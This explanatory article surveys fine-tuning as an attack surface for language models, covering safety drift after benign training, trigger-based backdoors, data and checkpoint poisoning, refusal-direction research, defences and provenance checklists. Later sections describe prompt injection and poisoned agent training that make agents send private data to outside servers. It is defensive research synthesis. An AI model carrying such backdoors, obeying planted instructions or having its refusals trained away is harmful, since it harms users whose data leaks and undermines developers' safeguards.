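# Fine-tuning as an attack surface: how later training can weaken safeguards or plant harmful behaviour

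## Training in rounds, and what a later round can undo

Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Their behaviour depends on their weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and developers adjust them in several rounds. Fine-tuning is any further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. Developers use it, among other things, to add safeguards, which are trained behaviours that limit harm, above all refusal of harmful requests. But the safeguards are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so whoever trains it next can weaken them, on purpose or without noticing, and can add behaviour that nobody else wanted. This makes fine-tuning an attack surface, a place where someone can interfere with a system. Most organisations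 that depend on these models cannot simply avoid fine-tuning, because it is also the ordinary way to fit a general model to a particular job.

### The usual order of training

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest round, teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but little tendency to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this round adds little raw capability and mostly shapes how the model responds.

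Preference training follows, using judgements of which of two answers is better. One method fits a separate reward model to those judgements, then trains the language model to score well with it. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In reinforcement learning, usually the developer's last major round, the model produces its own outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be another model, or a program that checks whether a proof is valid or code passes its tests.

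The rounds differ enormously in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in building a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter model first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then went through two shorter stages of 100 billion tokens each, one to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code and one for long documents. These three stages took about 47 days. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which are the main source of refusals, together took about nine days.

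Developers vary the order. Those who build reasoning models and agents often skip preference training, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). Others add a final round of distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs or scores. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes training a single released model on token-by-token scores from more than ten "teacher" models, each trained for one domain. The released model's supervised data already contained answers written by DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, GLM, MiniMax and Qwen models, so other developers' models influenced its behaviour before it reached any customer. The data also included about 135,000 safety examples in seven languages. Some developers also use merging, which combines the weights of several trained models into one. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes merging several fine-tuned models, then distilling specialists into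 the merged model.

After the developer releases a model, others can train it further. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and change them. If not, the provider may run a fine-tuning service, which trains the model on a customer's data without handing over the weights. Other organisations fine-tune, merge and distil again, and publish the results for others to build on. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one point in training) can therefore be the product of work by people who have never heard of one another.

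### What the fine-tuning loss leaves out

Training works by making a number called the loss smaller. In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs a prompt xᵢ with a target answer yᵢ, and the developer looks for the change in the weights that solves

minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the set of existing weights, Δθ is the change to them, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ) is the probability that the changed model assigns to the target answer yᵢ given the prompt xᵢ. The loss is small when this probability is high for every target answer.

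The sum covers only the new examples. If none of them shows a refusal of a harmful request, a model that still declines to explain how to rob a bank can have exactly the same loss as one that explains it. The old weights enter only as the starting point. A short run of small steps leaves much of the old behaviour in place, but no term in the formula rewards keeping it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes harmless fine-tuning in these terms. The data contain no harmful content and no examples of refusal, yet the resulting model typically complies with far more harmful requests, sometimes after as few as 100 training examples. A developer can add a penalty to the standard loss for departures from the original model's answers, or mix refusals into the data.

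Reinforcement learning has a similar gap. A grader that checks only whether code runs does not reward refusals, so the developer has to add safety tasks to what the grader scores, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. A cheaper method trains a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the weights, while the original weights stay fixed. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replaced each weight matrix W that they wanted to adapt with

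W + BA

W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. It stays frozen, and training changes only A and B. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, called the rank, is much smaller than d or k. (Hu and colleagues also multiplied BA by a fixed scaling constant.) B starts as all zeros, so at the first step BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before.

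A matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, a size found in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 98,000 when r = 4. By adapting only some of the matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to save for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. People can easily share a file that small and swap it in and out of a running model. They can also add BA into W permanently, which leaves a matrix of the original shape and no separate adapter to inspect.

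### How the problem became known

In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Meta had already released the weights of Llama-2. Safety work on such models had concentrated on what people could make them do with prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how fine-tuning affected the models' safety.

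They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, and gave them to each model before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 (the model declines or changes the subject) to 5 (it fully complies). The harmfulness score is the average rating, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

Ten examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, at a cost of less than $0.20, took GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the model had not merely memorised ten bad answers. Harmless data did less damage, but the direction was the same in every case:

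| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting figures differ because Qi and colleagues used a different system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) with each dataset. They kept each prompt the same before and after training.

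Alpaca is a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers that an OpenAI model wrote; Dolly has about 15,000 examples written by employees of the company Databricks. Qi and colleagues first removed the examples that touched on safety, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to imitate a customer who takes no precautions. Their results for harmless data therefore apply to instruction sets without most of their refusals, and the original sets may do less damage. Careless training settings increased the damage, and the harmfulness rate reached 46.4% when the researchers trained Llama-2 on Alpaca with larger steps and smaller batches than the official recipe recommends.

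LoRA gave no protection. After 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 reached 80.6% with LoRA and 80.0% with full fine-tuning. After Alpaca, LoRA did worse, at 25.2% against 16.1%, though the two methods used different settings, so that gap may not mean much. LoRA freezes the original weights W, but the model computes with W + BA, so training the adapter can still change its behaviour.

An ordinary quality check would not have caught the change either. On MT-Bench, a general test of conversational ability scored out of 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, still well above the largest Llama-2 chat model. OpenAI's screening of customers' training data at the time did not stop the fine-tuning jobs. The researchers reported their results to the company before publishing. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford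 HAI policy brief for lawmakers by the same team, concludes that a closed model that customers can fine-tune carries risks much closer to those of an open one.

Later work has repeated and extended both results. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that 84 of 138 harmless fine-tunes raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points.

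### Drift, backdoors and the people behind them

All of the changes in the table are safety drift, a change in safeguards after further training that appears without a trigger. Anyone who tests the model with a good set of harmful requests will see it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that drift can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

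A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a word or phrase, but Li and colleagues also list topics, long text templates and cues that carry over from one language to another. Qi and colleagues planted a simple backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the trigger and 63.3% with it. On 330 requests, 4.2% is about fourteen harmful answers, compared with about six from the original model. A tester who did not know the trigger could easily have approved the backdoored model. One round of training can also plant a backdoor while shifting the model's refusals in general, so finding drift does not rule out a backdoor.

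How a model came to be unsafe is a separate matter, and there are three broad causes.

A later round of fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues imagine a customer who fine-tunes a model to help high-school students study, trusting the developer's safeguards and adding none of their own. The fine-tuned model then answers requests it used to refuse, and students may discover this before the customer does.

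Some users deliberately change a model for their own use. For example, a crime novelist who is tired of refusals can download an open-weight model and train the refusals away on a home computer. Someone who wants a model to write working malware can use the same method.

The remaining cause is an outsider who tampers with someone else's model. Suppose a shop trains its customer-service assistant on a public collection of questions and answers. A contributor to that collection could slip in entries that make the assistant recommend a fraudulent repair firm whenever a customer mentions one brand of phone. This is called poisoning, which means putting material into training data to change what the model learns. Li and colleagues note that organisations commonly gather instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source volunteers, and have trouble vetting it. An outsider can also upload a LoRA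 adapter that already contains a backdoor and wait for people to download it.

Causes and outcomes match only loosely. Accidents produce drift, but it is hard to see how one would produce a backdoor triggered by a cue someone chose. An outsider has good reason to prefer a backdoor, because the victim will probably test the model before using it. The novelist has nobody to hide from, but a customer of a fine-tuning service might need to hide a change from a provider that tests the finished model. Qi and colleagues built their backdoor to illustrate that situation. The cause also limits which defences can work. Mixing refusals into the training data is sensible for the school's supplier but useless against the novelist, who will leave them out.

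### Measures

Refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines. It should be high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones, so the figure means little unless we know which prompts it covers. A falling refusal rate does not always mean rising harm, because a badly damaged model may stop refusing but produce gibberish that is no use to anyone. Cao and colleagues separated these cases by sorting answers into refusals, deflections (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text.

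The harmfulness score captures more but depends on a judge. Qi and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of human raters on 400 answers. On a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 once they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful. Small differences in average score are therefore weak evidence.

Attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker intended. In a study of backdoors, the test prompts contain the trigger. In a study of drift, the figure is usually the share of harmful requests that the model carries out, and researchers use the term even when there is no attacker. Figures from different tests are hard to compare. The Llama-2 model that Qi and colleagues trained on Alpaca scored 16.1% on their own requests, with GPT-4 as judge. It scored 5.2% on AdvBench,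 a public list of 520 harmful instructions, with a judge that only searched for keywords. The Llama-2 model trained on 100 harmful examples instead scored higher on AdvBench, with 95.6% compared with 80.0% on the researchers' own requests.

For detectors, the companion figure is the false-positive rate, the share of clean models, jobs or inputs that a detector wrongly flags. Even a rate that sounds low can make a detector unusable when real attacks are rare. Suppose a fine-tuning service receives 1,000 jobs, ten of them poisoned, and its detector catches nine of the ten with a false-positive rate of 5%. It will also flag about fifty clean jobs, so roughly five out of every six customers whose jobs are flagged will have done nothing wrong.

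## Why further training weakens safeguards

Fine-tuned models usually keep most of their general ability, even when they lose their refusals, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The fine-tuning loss has no term for refusing harmful requests, but that alone can't explain the difference, because it has no term for French or arithmetic either. Researchers have proposed several explanations of safety drift that address why refusal in particular is so easy to lose, and some of them are compatible.

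### The opening words of an answer

Refusals usually begin with the same few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to one set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) suspected that safety training had changed little beyond those openings. When they forced the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the model to continue such an opening with a refusal.

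Safety training can therefore succeed by changing a few tokens. The probability of a harmful answer h to a prompt x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening tokens multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening, so safety training can suppress the whole answer by making only the opening unlikely. When Qi, Panda and colleagues compared base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Google's Gemma on harmful answers, the token probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples then changed the probabilities of the opening tokens most. The safety-trained model gives a compliant opening a low probability, so the loss there is high and produces a large correction. Llama-2's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two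 training steps and to 87.9% after six.

The most persuasive evidence in "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" comes from an experiment that changed the fine-tuning loss. The new loss kept the probabilities of an answer's first five tokens close to the original model's, while leaving later tokens nearly free to change. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2 complied with 4.6% of harmful test requests with this constraint and 88.9% without it. After fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4%. The constraint had little effect on performance in most tasks, though accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

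The researchers ran these tests on only two models, each with about seven billion parameters. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2's rate to 23.4% but left Gemma's at 2.0%, barely above its starting point. Both models had shallow safeguards, so shallowness alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers also trained a version of Llama-2 to return to refusing after a harmful opening. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened this version's safeguards less, but harmful fine-tuning could still break them.

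Shallowness also depends on how developers do the safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary direct preference optimization with a version that trains in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. The model's internal activity also carries information about harm deep into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined this activity after inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers. The later the marker was inserted, the more clearly the activity distinguished harmful text from harmless text.

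### Refusal directions

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in that space in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

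r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They computed r at many layers and positions and kept the version that controlled refusal best. Erasing the part of the activations along r largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding r made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

If refusal depends on one direction, ordinary training might disable refusal by moving that direction. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) recomputed the refusal direction while training Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data, and strongly in the layers near the output. They then added a penalty for changes in how far each training example's activations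 extended along the original direction. A mild penalty reduced both the drift and the harmful answers without hurting performance on the training task. A strong penalty reduced harmful answers further but made the models worse at the task. This is better evidence than a correlation that the drift weakens refusal, although penalising changes to the activations in general might have produced some of the same benefit.

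Refusal probably involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with safety refusals lying closer to one another than to refusals based on a lack of ability or an unclear request. Pushing a model along any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, model refusal as a cone, meaning all the points reachable by adding non-negative amounts of several directions. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples, its activations on harmful prompts moved away from the original cone and the cone itself rotated, while attack success rose. But harmful examples teach compliance directly, so this result does little to explain why a mathematics dataset would have the same effect.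 The movement could also accompany the loss of refusal without causing it.

### Whether the refusal signal survives

*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes instead that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm mostly intact but disrupts the last stage of computation, which turns that recognition into a refusal. The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 extra refusal examples, which brought its attack success rate to zero. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples then raised it to 59.6%. When they decoded the activations at each layer as if they were the final output, they found that the signal for refusing still rose through the later layers, but the signal for complying now rose earlier and higher.

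They also copied the final-layer activation from the model before fine-tuning into the model after it, which restored 96.9% of the lost margin in favour of refusal. This does little to show where the damage occurred, because the final activation almost determines the next token, so copying it would restore refusal in any case. The repair experiments are stronger evidence that the model could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. A model that had lost the distinction would presumably need more than ten examples to relearn it.

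In the same experiments, gradient conflict made the damage to safety worse, but most of the damage occurred even with little conflict. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. A popular idea holds that harmless data damages safety because a few unusual examples have gradients that oppose those of safety training. The researchers compared the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict to 100 random ones. In a model with 256 extra refusal examples, attack success reached 54.2% with the low-conflict set and 83.0% with the random set.

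However, their full fine-tuning on the 100 random examples also cut Llama's score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and 5,000 examples cut it to 28.0%, close to guessing. Some of the apparent loss of safety may therefore come from general damage to the model. Qwen2.5-7B provides clearer evidence of weakened safeguards, because it lost less than five points on MMLU while its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

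LoRA weakened safeguards far less than full fine-tuning at first. After 100 examples, attacks on the standard Llama model succeeded 2.4% of the time with LoRA and 75.4% with full fine-tuning, but after 5,000 examples the LoRA figure was 44.8%. This may help explain why LoRA gave no protection in the 2023 experiments that used the whole Alpaca dataset.

### Updates that start out harmless

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from the puzzle of why harmless fine-tuning weakens safeguards. Earlier pruning experiments suggested that safety depends on a small part of a model's weights, because removing a particular 3% destroyed it while removing a random 3% did little. In a model with n weights, a random update puts on average only d/n of its squared length into any fixed set of d directions. With 100 safety-critical directions and three billion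 weights, that is one part in 30 million, so harmless fine-tuning should miss those directions almost entirely.

One explanation is that fine-tuning can start by moving the weights at right angles to the safety-critical directions, then turn towards those directions because the gradient changes as the weights move.

A toy example, which is only an illustration and not taken from their experiments, shows how. Suppose a model has two weights, t for the task and s for safety, and safety holds while |s| ≤ 1. The task loss is

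½(t − 4)² + 0.5ts

so the gradient is (t − 4 + 0.5s, 0.5t). Training starts at t = s = 0, and each step subtracts 0.5 times the gradient.

| Step | Gradient | New position (t, s) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−4, 0) | (2, 0) | untouched |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | (3, −0.5) | holds |
| 3 | (−1.25, 1.5) | (3.625, −1.25) | broken |

At the start t is zero, so changing s makes no difference to the loss. Once t has moved to 2, lowering s lowers the loss, and training does so. Anyone who inspected only the first update would have approved it. A rule that blocked movement in s at every step would have kept the model safe and still let t reach 4, but the loss could then never fall below zero. The unblocked run has already reached about −2.2 by the third step. (Unlike a real fine-tuning loss, this one has no lower limit, so only the first few steps are of interest.)

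Springer and colleagues treat the general case by expanding the path of the weights θ from their starting point θ*. After a short training time τ,

θ(τ) − θ* ≈ −τg + (τ²/2)(∇g)g

Here g is the starting gradient and ∇g is the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. If g is at right angles to the safety-critical directions, the first term does not affect safety, but the second term may. In the toy example, the second term changes s by about −τ².

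The damage depends on how far the weights move in those directions and how sensitive the model is there. Close to the starting point it is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where Δθ is the change in the weights and F, the Fisher matrix, measures how sharply the model's answers change in each direction. If the drift grows as τ², where τ is training time, the damage grows at least as fast as τ⁴ because the formula squares the drift. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by about sixteen, which could look like a sudden collapse after little early change.

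The experiments support parts of this. F did have a few dominant directions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and measured how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, updates from bad medical advice and risky financial advice overlapped about as much as those from openly harmful data, while updates from ordinary datasets overlapped much less. Harmfulness followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama's harmfulness score rose from 1.11 to between 1.4 and 1.8 after training on ordinary data, to 3.7 or 3.8 on the bad advice, and to 4.5 on the harmful set.

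However, nobody has measured whether updates turn toward a sensitive region during training, which is the new claim. Calculating the curvature term took too much computation even for these small models. A high overlap score shows only that the weights ended up in a sensitive region, and they may have moved straight there from the first step. The score also did not clearly track harmfulness with LoRA, and it failed to flag a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data.

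The proof assumes a starting model that is already optimal at every safety skill, though the researchers say weaker conditions would do. The degradation they call inevitable follows only where the theorem's conditions hold. Two of their own LoRA runs on Llama, one on dialogue summaries and one on mathematics, ended at 1.10, slightly below the original model.

### Can safety and capability be separated?

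Several of these accounts suggest defending a model by finding its safety directions and preventing fine-tuning from changing the model along them. This works well only if those directions have little effect on anything besides safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and extracted the strongest directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. This preserved more of both the new mathematical skill and the new harmfulness than keeping an equally large part in random directions.

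The researchers next trained models on a mix of mathematics and about one-fifth harmful data. For Qwen-2.5 7B, this raised mathematics accuracy from 74% to 81% and the harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96. Removing the supposed safety directions from the resulting weight updates shrank both increases together. It lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness no faster. Whole updates from useful and harmful training overlapped more with each other than the harmful updates did with the original safety training.

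This is strong evidence against a separate safety region in the weights, at least one that these linear methods can find. It is weaker evidence against the refusal direction described by Arditi and colleagues. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations and found that harmful and useful prompts shared much of the same space, but they used a method based on the directions that account for most of the variation. A single direction could control refusal while accounting for very little of that variation.

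The entanglement also varies by task. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) describes four fine-tuning settings and a score for how much the examples that help with the task also disturb another behaviour. Three of the settings showed a trade-off. For example, training on code increased stereotype bias, and training on medical questions generally made models less truthful. In the fourth, the score was only 0.08, and the model could improve at its task without getting worse elsewhere. These tests concern bias and truthfulness more than refusal, but they are evidence against any general rule that safety and capability must rise or fall together. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) call the idea of a small safety subspace contested, and their software lets users test the idea on their own models.

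### Harmless requests the model would have refused

Other explanations focus on the data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work that attributes weakened safeguards to similarity between the fine-tuning data and the original safety data, or to an "elasticity" effect, in which the sheer amount of pretraining pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes looking at what each example changes. An example that pairs a harmful request with a compliant answer trains the model to answer instead of refusing. An example that pairs a harmless request with a helpful answer does the same if the model would have mistakenly refused that request. The researchers asked whether training on the second kind of example also makes the model more likely to answer harmful requests.

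Researchers altered harmless requests so that the model tended to refuse them, kept the original harmless answers, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. One comparison on Llama-3.1-8B used two datasets with the same alarming keywords and the same answers, but the keywords always came at the end of the request in the first and were scattered through it in the second. Before training, the model refused 94% of the requests in the first dataset and 91% in the second. After training, attack success on harmful requests was 5% with the first dataset and 69% with the second. When each request contained only one scattered keyword, the model initially refused 33% of the requests, and attack success after training was 11%.

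The researchers conclude that two conditions are both necessary. The model must start with many refusals to unlearn, and it must have no easy shortcut, such as learning to ignore the end of a request. A second experiment varied only the first condition, using four rewordings of the same 100 requests with the same answers. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. After training on each version, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, again on a scale of 1 to 5.

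The main test covered three models and three sets of harmful requests. In all nine combinations, the altered data did more damage than any other harmless dataset. On one set, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.82 after the altered data, 1.13 after ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after openly harmful data. An automatic content filter flagged none of the altered examples.

These results show that the transfer can happen, but not that it causes the drift people see with ordinary datasets, because the ordinary data in this study hardly changed the models. Most instruction sets contain few requests that a chat model would refuse, so training on them gives it little chance to unlearn refusal. *DataShield* (2026) proposes a broader hypothesis that could explain the drift, which is that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general, whether or not it would have refused the training requests. Wang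 and colleagues also used a single training run for each cell of the keyword comparison, have no way to tell in advance whether a dataset offers a shortcut, and do not establish the underlying mechanism.

### What the explanations predict about defences

Each account favours some defences and gives reason to doubt others.

| Explanation | Should work | Should fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training shapes mainly the opening words | Holding the first tokens close to the original model's, or training refusal deeper into answers | Constraining only the later tokens |
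| Refusal depends on a few directions | Keeping those directions stable during training | Protecting one direction when several matter |
| Fine-tuning disrupts the route from recognising harm to refusing | Adding a few refusal examples afterwards | Removing only the examples that conflict most with safety |
| Updates turn towards safety-critical directions | Tracking those directions throughout training | Checking or correcting only the first update |
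| Answering wrongly refused requests weakens refusal in general | Checking which training requests the original model refuses | Screening only for harmful content |

The predictions conflict most clearly over whether protecting safeguards reduces capability. If Ponkshe and colleagues are right, blocking the safety directions should always reduce it somewhat. Du and colleagues found that a strong penalty did so, but a mild one reduced harm without hurting task performance. Asif and Amiri discouraged changes inside the refusal cone, which also kept attack success near the original models' level while task performance remained competitive. A partial constraint may therefore protect safeguards with little loss of capability, even where safety and capability cannot be completely separated.

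## Listing who can change the model at each round

A customer who adds refusals to the training data, or penalises changes to the refusal directions, protects the model only during their own round of training. Other people may have altered the weights before the customer received them, or may alter them later. The first practical step is therefore to list everything that has changed the weights or still could, and who controls each item.

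### Working backwards from the finished model

The result of a training run depends on the starting weights, the examples or scores the model learned from, and the code and settings that controlled the run. People can also change weights without training, by merging models or editing a saved file. A reviewer can draw up the list by working back from the finished checkpoint one step at a time, recording these inputs and who could have written to each. If an input came from another model, the reviewer repeats the process for that model. Where the history can't be traced any further, the reviewer enters "unknown". Checks on the inputs can't cover that part of the model's history, so tests of the finished model have to cover it.

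Suppose a shop builds a customer-service assistant from a downloaded model. The model's web page describes it as a merge of two others, both fine-tuned from the same Meta release. The shop trains a LoRA adapter on 2,000 exchanges from its own chats and 4,000 from a public collection, which a larger model has rewritten in a politer style. The shop's list of who can change the model should include Meta, the two people who fine-tuned its release, whoever supplied their data, the person who merged the results, the contributors to the public collection, the developer of the larger model and the shop's own staff. It should also include the shop's customers, because anything they typed into the chat may now be training data. The engineers could overlook many of these people if they thought of their sources as one model and one dataset.

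Someone other than the owner can often write to an input. For example, a company may own every record of its agents' work but have no control over the websites those agents visited.

| What changes the weights | Who can write to it | What they could change | Which check applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint and later saved copies | The developer, anyone who re-uploads the model, anyone with access to the storage | Anything, including a backdoor | Verify the developer's signature, scan for hidden triggers, and test safeguards before training |
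| Public datasets | Contributors, maintainers, owners of the web pages behind the text | Refusals, opinions, responses to a trigger | Fix one version, record where each part came from, and screen it |
| Human raters | The raters, their employer, users who rate answers | What the model treats as a good answer | Give several raters the same answers, and mix in answers with known ratings |
| Records of agents at work | Anyone who controls a page, file or tool that the agent used | Which actions the agent takes | Collect records in a closed environment, and compare each action with the task |
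| Reinforcement learning graders | Staff who write the tests, the developer of a grader model | Any behaviour that earns a high score, including cheating | Read high-scoring outputs, and keep the scoring code out of the model's reach |
| Teacher models | The teacher's developer and everyone who influenced the teacher | Style, refusals, unwanted traits | Record the teacher's exact version, and test the teacher as well as its answers |
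| Adapters | The person who trained the adapter, anyone who can replace the file | Anything the adapted model does | Keep the adapter as a separate file, and test the model with it attached |
| Merges | Everyone who trained any of the merged models | Safeguards, or a backdoor carried over from one model | List the inputs of every merged model, and test the result |
| Training code and settings | The developer's staff, authors of the software they use | Which text earns a reward or a penalty, and which data the run uses | Review changes, and compare the data the run used with the plan |

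Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the policy institute IAPS, is not very worried about poisoned data that gives a model a general political slant, because the slant would show up across many topics and evaluators could find it by questioning the model repeatedly. Behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase would escape that test. People on the list who could train the model to respond to a cue with a particular action therefore deserve the closest attention.

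For public datasets, the list should go back to pretraining. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, reports that an agent backdoor planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text still worked about 92% of the time in the largest model after clean fine-tuning.

### Three ways into an agent

Agents are models that act for a user by browsing websites or using software tools. To train them cheaply, developers often have a strong teacher model carry out tasks, record what it saw and did, and fine-tune a smaller model on the records. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on this process through the dataset, the environment where the teacher works, and the smaller model's starting checkpoint.

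The researchers used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses a company's software tools to help simulated customers of a shop or an airline. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. In both, the attacker aimed to make the agent send private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared. The researchers measured attack success and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

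In the dataset attack, the attacker poses as a supplier of training records. Adding 100 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones made the τ-Bench agent leak information in 97% of the test tasks. On WebArena, the attack succeeded 99% of the time when 1% of the examples were poisoned. The poisoned agents completed ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who checked only performance would not have noticed the poisoning.

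The environment attack requires no access to the dataset. The attacker controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses and plants instructions there to make the teacher leak information. The teacher's mistake then enters the training data as an example to copy. In the WebArena test, other models first labelled the records and judged their quality, but poisoned records passed both steps. The final datasets contained 200 poisoned examples out of about 4,000 for τ-Bench and 1,242 out of about 54,000 for WebArena.

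Planting instructions in material that an agent reads is called prompt injection, and it can work without any training. Boisvert and colleagues therefore tested the smaller models on the same planted text before and after fine-tuning:

| Benchmark | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 17% | 100% | 22.6% → 43.8% |
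| WebArena | 41% | 91.7% | 0.6% → 16.3% |

Fine-tuning made an unreliable attack dependable. The poison's share of the increase in attack success is less certain, especially on WebArena, where the original model could hardly complete a task. Some of the increase may have come from learning how to act on websites. Giving the same planted text to the poisoned models and to models trained on clean records would separate the two effects.

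For the checkpoint attack, the researchers fine-tuned models that already had a backdoor on clean data, as an unsuspecting customer would. Attack success stayed above 90% on τ-Bench after up to 5,000 clean examples, and at 100% on WebArena. However, half of the original τ-Bench data and a quarter of the WebArena data had been malicious, and a backdoor planted with fewer malicious examples might be easier to remove.

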